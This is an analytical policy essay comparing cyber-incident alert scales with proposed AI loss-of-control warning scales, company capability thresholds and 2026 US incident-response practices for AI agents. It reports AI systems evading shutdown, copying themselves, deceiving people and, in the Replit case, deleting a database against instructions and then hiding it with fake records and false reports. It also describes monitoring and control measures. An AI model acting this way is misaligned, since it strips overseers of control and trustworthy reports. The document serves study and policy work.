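In the winter of 2020–21, the government used coordination groups for two large attacks, both described in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Russia's foreign intelligence service had access as early as January 2019 to the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. The service hid a backdoor in a genuine version of Orion, and from early 2020 it used this and other techniques to attack agencies and companies.

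The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued an emergency directive on 13 December 2020 with measures that federal agencies had to take. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, the National Security Council activated a coordination group three days later, so agencies already had binding instructions from CISA before the group existed. The response was quick, but the attackers had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years, and no rating scale can start a response to an attack that nobody has noticed.

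In March 2021 Microsoft reported that other attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The US government later linked the attackers to China's Ministry of State Security. The US government also set up a second group, which involved several companies more fully than earlier groups had.

Companies had information and abilities that the government lacked. Microsoft knew its own software, and with companies actively involved in the group, it quickly produced a one-click tool that helped victims fix their servers. Agencies told GAO that working with companies had made the response more efficient. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and investigators had trouble collecting evidence because some agencies had kept better records than others. Competing companies would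 probably have more of these problems than agencies under one president.

In the SolarWinds case, the FBI and the Justice Department narrowed the number of targeted victims outside government from a worst case of 16,800 to fewer than 100, according to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021). This better information let investigators go straight to the organisations that needed help, which a higher rating on the scale could not have done.

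The White House ended both groups' surge efforts on 19 April 2021, about four months after the first group began. It explained that far more customers had installed the fixes and there were fewer victims. CISA had developed a way to track how many Exchange servers were still exposed, so officials could base the decision partly on a measurement. In January 2022 some agencies were still dealing with SolarWinds, though now through ordinary procedures.

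The reviews were weaker. The National Security Council spent 60 days reviewing the SolarWinds response. Several officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, although the annex requires one after every coordination group. Skipping this review was a poor choice because the Exchange group had tried the closer partnership with companies that the White House wanted to repeat.

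### An alert without a clear end

In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CISA published a notice called "Shields Up". It urged every American organisation to prepare for disruptive cyberattacks and to report suspicious activity more readily than usual. The notice resembled an orange terrorism alert, in that it gave general advice and named no particular target. It had no level on the severity schema because there was no incident to rate.

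CISA had good reason to warn early. Checking backups and updating software is much less of a burden than a serious attack, and most of these precautions are useful even if no attack comes. But the notice had no expiry date or stated condition for ending it. Officials could count the Exchange servers that still needed fixing, but there is no similar way to measure the remaining danger from a hostile government.

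Temporary vigilance tends to become routine or be forgotten during a long alert. If CISA wanted permanently better security, it could have called its advice a new minimum standard and kept "Shields Up" for periods of unusual danger. An organisation already on alert has no obvious way to respond to another "Shields Up" warning.

### Orders for the military, requests for companies

The US armed forces have a separate five-level scale for their networks, the cyberspace protection conditions, which run from 5 up to 1 like DEFCON. Units must act on these readiness levels, and at the highest ones they concentrate on protecting the most critical functions. Obama's annex makes the secretary of defense responsible for incidents on military networks, so the same department can assess the danger, order the precautions and repair the damage.

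CISA's emergency directives give it some of this power over civilian agencies, but it has much less over companies. The OSCE's *National Cyber Incident Classification Handbook* notes that stopping an attack often depends on people outside government quickly making difficult decisions, such as whether to disconnect equipment or suspend a service. A company can learn from a severity level that officials are worried, but it still has to decide whether responding is worth losing a day's sales.

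Even reporting was voluntary for companies under the US-CERT guidelines. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directed CISA to write a rule requiring certain companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such a rule would help analysts score attacks on private networks, but companies would have much longer to report than federal agencies, which get one hour, and a reporting duty alone would not require them to act. The OSCE sees a trade-off in how widely to apply these duties. Countries that collect reports from everyone learn about more incidents, but cannot expect all the reports to be as detailed and reliable as those from operators of critical infrastructure.

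CISA (2024) published a draft update of the national response plan for public comment in December 2024. The draft describes possible roles for government, companies and civil society, but CISA says it is not a step-by-step manual and could not be one, because every incident is different. Cyberattacks do vary much more than reactor accidents, but that doesn't fully justify leaving out the first few steps. Agencies and companies could agree beforehand on whom to call, which records to keep and who may approve a shutdown, without knowing what the next attack will look like.

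Nine years after the schema appeared, the United States also lacked consistent figures on the harm from cyber incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) recommends that companies' reports include standard, regularly updated measures of impact, and that one federal body collect and publish the results. Officials could then check whether incidents rated 4 did more damage than those rated 3, and correct the weights if not.

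## Warning scales proposed for AI

Researchers have proposed several warning scales for AI, but few would require anyone to act. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published the most detailed one, which has six levels for loss-of-control risk. IST gives criteria for each level but doesn't say how anyone should respond. The proposal closest to a readiness scale is modelled on bank regulation. AI developers would tighten their controls as the risk grew, although they would take part voluntarily at first.

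The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, has an older scale. Another proposal, the AI Development Readiness Condition, copies DEFCON's numbering, with 5 for the early stages of AI and 1 for imminent threats. It was intended as a worldwide standard to help governments choose safety measures, but it does not define the levels in between, specify who would declare them, or list measures for any level. The scale also tracks how far AI has advanced, which rarely reverses, so the alert would almost never be relaxed.

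### The behaviours IST would watch for

IST's scale uses "indications and warning", a method that American intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to spot missile launches and military build-ups before they happened. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes between an indicator, a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Analysts agree on the indicators first so that they know what to look for.

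The list of seven indicators came partly from a working group of AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts, which met privately four times between April and October 2025.

| Indicator | Behaviour | Example in the IST report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | An AI system secretly pursues unintended goals while appearing to follow the intended ones | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being tested |
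| Manipulation | It picks out vulnerable people and exploits them | Models learned to target vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | It systematically gives people false beliefs | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
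| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions or data beyond what its operators allow | None under this heading |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one in training | A game-playing agent trained with coins at the right-hand end of each level ignored coins placed elsewhere and kept going right |
| Model and behaviour drift | It gradually becomes less safe as it is updated and used | Feedback from users may reward persuasive answers over true ones |

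Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared, but they do not assign any of their eleven groups of examples to unauthorised resource acquisition. They classify the closest example, an experiment in which models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server, as scheming and self-preservation.

The examples also differ greatly in how alarming they are. One is a study of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code, about 12% of which had security vulnerabilities. The report treats this as goal misgeneralisation, since the models completed the code without making it secure. But human programmers write insecure code too, and the report gives no comparison with them. Without one, insecure code is as weak a sign as the lit office windows in the RYAN programme. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so nobody can check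 how often any of these behaviours leads to one.

### The six levels

The next table condenses IST's criteria. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Name and colour | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency, black | Control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; and/or an AI system has pursued the wrong goals autonomously, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |
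| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 3 | High, orange | Production incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments or uses; two or more indicators in the same system; and/or behaviours that used to be sporadic becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
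| 2 | Medium, yellow | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployed systems |
| 1 | Low, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 0 | Baseline, white | No indications in research, testing or production |

The names and colours are the same as those of the US scale for cyber incidents, which the authors cite as a useful reference. They announce five warning levels but list six. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), published the same month, they again refer to five, calling them "severity levels". They may not be counting level 0, at which there is nothing to warn about. The inconsistency is minor, but in an emergency it could be unclear whether "the third level" meant level 2 or level 3.

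IST leaves companies and governments to decide how to respond at each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the levels as thresholds for an escalated response and promise later publications on reducing the risk. They do not say who would declare a level, and they take no formal position on the level at the time of writing. In the Q&A, Verma says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and intervene. But two policymakers who heard that the level had risen from 2 to 3 could intervene in quite different ways, or each wait for the other to act.

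The levels do not correspond to probabilities either. The paper argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority, but it does not say which level corresponds to that chance. A cloud-computing company therefore could not get the probability it needs for the cost-loss rule from the alert level.

IST's scale also has no rule for lowering the level. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any indication, even in research, and researchers have already published many. Unless old evidence expires, the scale can never return to level 0, and one serious incident could keep it at a higher level for years. The American terrorism scale also got stuck, but IST's criteria would keep the level up even if officials wanted to lower it.

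### One incident at three levels

A single incident can meet IST's criteria for different levels, and one of the report's examples shows how far apart those levels can be. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the incident isolated and quickly contained.

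This belongs at level 2 as an isolated production incident. But the paper links this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Two indicators in the same system are a criterion for level 3, and three in a single case are a criterion for level 4. The agent had also concealed its actions and caused measurable harm, which are two more criteria for level 4. The paper separates these criteria with semicolons and does not say whether one is enough or all must be met. A deleted database puts the world at level 4, the second-highest level, if one criterion is enough, but not if all are required, because such incidents were not widespread.

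Overlap between the indicators is part of the problem. IST's definition of self-preservation includes concealing errors, its definition of deception includes misrepresentation, and its definition of scheming includes made-up justifications. An AI system that lies about a single mistake can therefore display three indicators at once, though this doesn't make the lie any worse. Nuclear plants also count up to three, but they count separate physical barriers.

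In the Q&A, Verma offers a better way to separate levels 3 and 4, based on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the Replit incident stays below level 4, because the data could be restored despite the agent's claim that it couldn't. However, the listed criteria for level 4 do not include this test. Many measurable harms are reversible, and a system that nobody can switch off might not have harmed anyone yet. It would be better to ask directly whether the operators can still stop the system and restore what it changed.

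The criteria also depend heavily on where a behaviour appears. Indications seen only in research or controlled tests belong at levels 1 and 2, however capable the model is. If a company's most advanced model tried to escape during a test, the criteria, read literally, would rank this below a pattern of minor lies by customer-service chatbots. At the top of the scale, the levels depend on harm that has already happened. The paper acknowledges that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore of limited use as warnings.

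### Incidents that nobody reports

A scale that counts incidents also depends on how many of them become public. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a month and seriously misbehave in two out of every million. That makes 200 incidents, and if companies disclose 10% of them, the public learns of 20. A new reporting law that raised disclosure to 60% would increase the public count to 120 without any change in the danger. If use then grew tenfold while the agents became half as likely to misbehave on each task, there would be 1,000 incidents a month, 600 of them public. IST's terms "multiple" and "widespread" do not distinguish between changes in disclosure, use and the rate of misbehavior.

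Companies would also have a reason not to report hazards, because doing so could raise the alert level and lead to restrictions on them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) conclude that reporting should be mandatory, because AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early but have the least incentive to report it.

They also suggest a remedy for the counting problem from finance. Banks always expect some fraud, so they compare losses with a normal baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI scale could likewise respond to an unusual change in the rate of incidents. This would require developers to share data continuously and agree on what they are counting, which they do not yet do. For example, OpenAI's published estimate of how many users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts overlaps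 with Anthropic's measure of what it calls "disempowerment potential", but the two cannot be added together.

Even a good baseline would not help with a danger that might arrive in a single incident, so a scale also needs some triggers that do not depend on counting incidents.

### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez and colleagues include triggers of this kind in a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination. Assessors ask a series of questions:

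1. They check whether AI contributed to the incident and whether any legal exclusion applies, such as one for military uses.
2. They escalate immediately if an AI system has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the files that make up a model have leaked, or if its developer has lost control of it. Nobody has to show that harm followed.
3. They group the incident with earlier ones that share a cause and judge the severity of the whole group.
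4. They escalate severe harm if containing it requires several countries to work together. They also consider whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
5. They issue an alert if a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

An incident is classified in one of three ways. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The second step follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox.

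Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents. It escalated five, led to alerts for two and discarded three. The grouping step made a difference for the fake sexual images that users created with the Grok chatbot, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but the whole group was much more serious.

But the severity scores do not fully support this result. Escalation at that step requires level 4, and the researchers report that neither the Grok case nor a case of psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the procedure has no rule for combining scores. The researchers nevertheless list both cases as escalated. They were probably right that these harms deserved attention, but assessors who applied the scale strictly would not have escalated either case.

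The one loss-of-control case among the ten led only to an alert. A coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. An alert seems proportionate because the harm was limited, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to judge whether a developer had lost control. An immediate trigger for loss of control is of little use if the people applying it cannot find out whether that has happened.

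The procedure rates incidents that have already begun, so it is a severity scale combined with an instruction for countries to coordinate. The paper does not specify which body would run the procedure or what the countries would do once they were coordinating.

### Safety buffers modelled on bank regulation

A warning issued before an incident would need a source other than incident reports. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes using measurements of the AI systems themselves. The proposal is modeled on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. These rules require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital and let regulators demand extra capital during a credit boom.

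Mehta focuses on the systems that AI developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. In one of his proposal's two layers, company staff, outside testers and researchers report dangers to a government coordinator, who passes each report to a group that specializes in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has plans ready, such as cutting a system off from the network.

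The other layer sets the controls on each system using three measures. The first is an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R,

where *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is how many people and systems it can reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The other two measures are the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access, and a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

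Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. Multiplying this by the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the coordinator uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. A developer that withholds information therefore faces tighter controls, whereas under IST's criteria withholding it could keep the alert level lower.

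The agent has had 1,680 hours of testing, but 1,200 of these came from the developer's own staff and count as only 360. With outside testers included, the weighted total is 588 hours, below the required 1,000. The agent's safety score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore limit the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more independent testing. DEFCON has planned actions of this kind, but IST's scale does not. All the numbers here are placeholders that a pilot would have to replace.

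Measuring autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry is flawed because older systems would look safer as the industry became more autonomous, even if they had not changed. If a rival introduced a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the research agent's autonomy score would fall by half, and its compute-at-risk would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier. A fixed scale for autonomy would avoid this, although someone would have to revise it as AI advanced.

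Mehta would also tighten controls on all the leading developers when capabilities were advancing unusually fast, and relax them when progress slowed. Most of the other AI scales lack a way to stand down. The coordinator would judge the pace by the growth rate of total compute-at-risk, benchmark results, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It would not have to follow these measures strictly, but it would have to explain each decision publicly. A dangerous result in a single test could also tighten controls immediately, without waiting for the slower averages.

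Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, should receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should do the technical evaluation. Neither can currently force a company to report or comply, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. He also warns that a coordinator with this much information could misuse it, for instance to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, so he recommends legal limits on how officials use the data.

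He takes seriously the objection that ratios and tiers could make the system look more rigorous than it is. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but nothing similar exists for AI capability. Developers would also try to improve their scores without becoming safer, as banks did with their risk estimates. The measures are still worth testing, because a pilot would show whether independent evaluators give the same system similar scores. Until then, a low score would not prove that a system is safe.

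### Scales for a loss of control that has begun

Two other proposals deal with what happens once an AI system is out of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
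- **Strict loss of control:** the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

The degrees are based on twelve scenarios from earlier writing, with economic damage as a rough measure of both harm and persistence. The line between the lower two is the economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events. All the boundaries are explicitly approximate. The scale measures severity, and its top degree is no use for coordinating a response, since nobody would be left to respond to extinction. Its advantage over IST's scale is that every degree takes into account how hard an event is to stop.

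Stix and colleagues also found that people disagree about what counts as loss of control. A bill in the US Senate would include any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. This could cover an ordinary software fault, so an authority using that definition would constantly raise false alarms. Other definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control, so an authority using them would raise the alarm only when it was too late. A shared scale would need a single definition before its levels were debated.

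Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, does attach actions to his three classes of incident.

| Class | If an AI system is deliberately resisting control | If control was lost by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems; use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, restricted environments and human checks |
| 1 | Network shutdowns; denial of computing power; an international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; division of national networks; emergency limits on computing |
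| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries; separation of their infrastructure |

Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Higher steps against a system that resists need approval from higher authorities, and each step stays in force until those authorities verify that the threat is gone. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, because they act quickly and are easy to reset. He generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2, where a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

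Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident, so his classes are circular if taken alone. A Class 1 incident is one severe enough to merit significant restrictions on infrastructure, which are also the response to a Class 1 incident. An official using only these classes would know how to respond to each one but couldn't determine which had been reached.

### AI thresholds in China's emergency system

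China already has a national emergency system that could provide the missing officials and procedures. Its emergency response law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 the government added AI security incidents to a list of dangers that require monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

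Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose fitting companies' own capability thresholds into the first two phases. Before an emergency, each developer would commit to adopting particular safeguards if its models became able to, say, help make a biological weapon. It would then test its models regularly against these thresholds. The researchers want regulators to require both the policies and the tests.

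The four phases are stages in managing an emergency, not levels of danger, but other Chinese documents do set levels. Guidelines from a national standards committee sort incidents involving generative AI into four severity levels. A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for model capabilities. Approaching a yellow line calls for stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a red line can stop further development or release.

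Thresholds like these can trigger action before any harm occurs, but they apply to one model at a time. A company that reached a yellow line would strengthen its own safeguards while its competitors carried on as before. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by recommending that companies warn each other of new dangers and set up direct channels to the authorities. They also want the authorities and computing providers to watch together for AI systems that are copying themselves. These measures would not create a shared alert level at which all of these groups would have to act.

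### Is any of them a readiness ladder?

| Proposal | What sets the level | Who decides | What follows | Kind of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Readiness Condition | Progress of AI | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Threat level |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | Observed behaviours and incidents | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Threat level at the bottom, severity scale at the top |
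| Gomez and colleagues | One incident or a group of related ones | Nobody named | International coordination, information sharing or nothing | Severity scale |
| Stix and colleagues | Harm and how hard it is to stop | Nobody named | Nothing tied to a degree | Severity scale |
| Gruetzemacher | Severity of an incident | Higher authorities for costlier steps | Containment, up to cutting off power | Severity scale with planned responses |
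| Zhang and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities found in tests | Developers, under government rules | The developer's planned safeguards | Readiness levels for one developer at a time |
| Mehta | A system's power, reach and test results, and the pace of the industry | A government coordinator | Set controls on developers | Closest to a readiness ladder |

None of these proposals is yet a true readiness ladder. Mehta comes closest because he provides measurable triggers, a coordinator, specific controls and a way to relax them. But his strictest controls apply to individual systems. The tightening during a surge, which would affect all the leading developers at once, has no numbered levels and no list of what each developer would do. Compliance would also be voluntary during the pilot.

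Combining IST's levels with Gruetzemacher's responses would be dangerous under the present criteria, even though each supplies what the other lacks. If any one criterion is enough for level 4, the Replit database deletion qualifies. A rule that paired level 4 with Class 1 measures would then have authorities shutting down networks over an incident that was already contained. Before anyone attaches disruptive actions to IST's levels, the scale needs rules for how many criteria must hold, over what period and for which systems.

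## What AI companies and governments have in place

The largest AI developers already tie some of their safeguards to what their models can do, and in October 2026 the US government began building a system for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements include some things the proposed AI scales lack, such as a workable definition of an incident and conditions for restarting a system after one. But each developer decides for itself how ready to be, and nobody can put all of them on alert at once.

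### The companies' own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels for three dangerous capabilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems without people. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model might run a whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

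Under that version, an internal safety group reviews the test results and recommends a level, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before any customer uses it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The third level was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It required better protection against theft of the model and stronger barriers to misuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided when to apply it. They applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because they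 could no longer rule out that the model was that dangerous, although they had not established that it was. The cost-loss rule supports such a decision if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm.

A test result that crosses one of these thresholds triggers safeguards chosen beforehand, somewhat like the emergency action levels at a nuclear plant. But the thresholds do not create a shared state of readiness. When Anthropic moved Claude Opus 4 to its third level, its competitors had no duty to act. Companies also have no agreed way to translate their levels into one another's. The Joint Chiefs had the same problem with their commands before 1959.

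A capability level also leaves out much of what an alert would need to cover. It describes what a model could do, so a company whose dangerous model is behaving well is at the same level as one whose equally dangerous model has just escaped from a test. And since a model rarely becomes less capable, the level doesn't indicate when an emergency is over.

Competition can even loosen safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. Under a shared alert scale, one developer's recklessness should instead make the others more cautious, though the provision is understandable for a company that fears losing ground to a less careful rival.

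Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to companies setting such thresholds at all. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that the acceptable level of risk to human life should be decided democratically, as it was for nuclear systems, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. The companies can answer that they had models to release and needed thresholds before legislators had agreed on any. Anthropic has presented its policy as a possible prototype for regulation.

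The objection is stronger against a company choosing the threshold than against a company applying it. Nuclear operators declare emergencies themselves, but they use tables of criteria that the regulator must approve. AI developers could likewise keep running the tests, which they are best placed to do, while someone accountable to the public decides which results are acceptable.

### When an agent breaks its limits

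The US government's main contribution so far concerns incidents rather than capabilities. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, which can act on their own. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, as President Trump ordered the executive branch to do in September.

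*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

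A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, the agencies' examples of control incidents outside computer security include an agent moving machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders, or making payments without permission.

A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system. An incident can be both if an AI agent breaks into someone else's network. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event counts as a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

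*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses "loss of control" for failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials watching only for those failures would have little to observe until very late. Control incidents and near misses are smaller and more frequent, so officials could track changes in their number and character as an early warning.

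The definition also avoids some of the double counting in IST's scale, since an agent that lies about one mistake counts as causing only one incident. Its weakness is the word "significant", which companies could interpret differently. A strict company might report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden website, while a lenient one might report only when its agent has got into another company's servers. The strict company would look much more dangerous, although it may just be reporting more honestly.

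The agencies do not treat an action as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This distinction helps engineers, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs a different fix from one that breaks its limits unprompted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of such attacks. The criticism is right for alerts, because in the first hour the operator may not know why its agent is attacking a hospital's network, and the hospital needs the same help in either case. The operator should report the incident first and determine the cause later, as a nuclear crew does.

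### From shutdown to restart

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these arrangements. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the files that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored.

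The agencies suggest detecting breaches with canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. They also warn developers not to rely too heavily on their monitors. Agents should have no access to the monitoring logs, and developers should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the system that reads it.

After an incident, people should verify the main facts, and models from a different family than the one that misbehaved should cross-check them. Independent sensors served the same purpose in the NORAD false alarms. A second copy of the same model would be an unreliable check because it might share the fault that caused the incident.

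TechRadar's contributor suggests another independent source of evidence, the records of the organisations whose systems an agent touches. The practices cover monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but he thinks they neglect the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The companies that run those systems have their own logs of the agent's actions, which the agent usually cannot alter. But companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, and some developers have taken nearly that long or longer to notify or confirm an incident, so the evidence can disappear before anyone knows to look for it.

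To prepare for incidents, developers should also use severity scoring and run drills. Scoring would help a company decide whether to wake its chief executive or leave a problem to the engineer on duty. Scores would help other companies only if they used the same method. Even the common formula for US cyber incidents leaves some room for inconsistency. If each AI developer invented its own scale, scores would be even less consistent, because one company's "high" could be another's "medium."

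In response, systems should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents, and staff should cancel any passwords and keys the agent obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Losing the ability to see danger is also a reason to act in a nuclear plant's control room.

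Before restarting the agents, a developer should rebuild the software from versions it has verified and check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. One suggested test is replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. The developer should then record its decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepts. If the incident happened during training, the developer must also avoid a recovery that teaches the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

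These conditions for lowering an alert level are better than those in most older alert systems. American officials had no test that could justify lowering the terrorism level from yellow, whereas a developer can at least show that a particular escape route is closed, though it can't show that there are no others.

The drawback is that the company's senior leaders decide when they are satisfied with the risk, and each day of the pause loses the company money and perhaps its lead over a competitor. The agencies recommend partnering with independent auditors and evaluators, but a voluntary document cannot give an auditor the power to keep a system switched off. The pause also applies only within the company. If an agent's escape is a good reason to pause similar agents there, it is also some reason to pause those at a competitor, but the competitor may not hear about it.

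### The demand for immediate disclosure

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office.

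Within a week, the Force had told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, including submitting visa applications to the State Department. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that the Force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but that the government had not said how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report. The Force also expects companies to cooperate with state and federal police, according to the Polish outlet RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

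The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that adopting its charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks. According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

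A company could reasonably be confused about its reporting duties. The Force said that reporting was not optional, but a week later three agencies asked companies to share information on control incidents voluntarily. Existing legal duties, such as those for reporting cyberattacks, still apply, but they may not cover an incident such as an agent filling in a live government form instead of a practice copy, which is not necessarily an attack.

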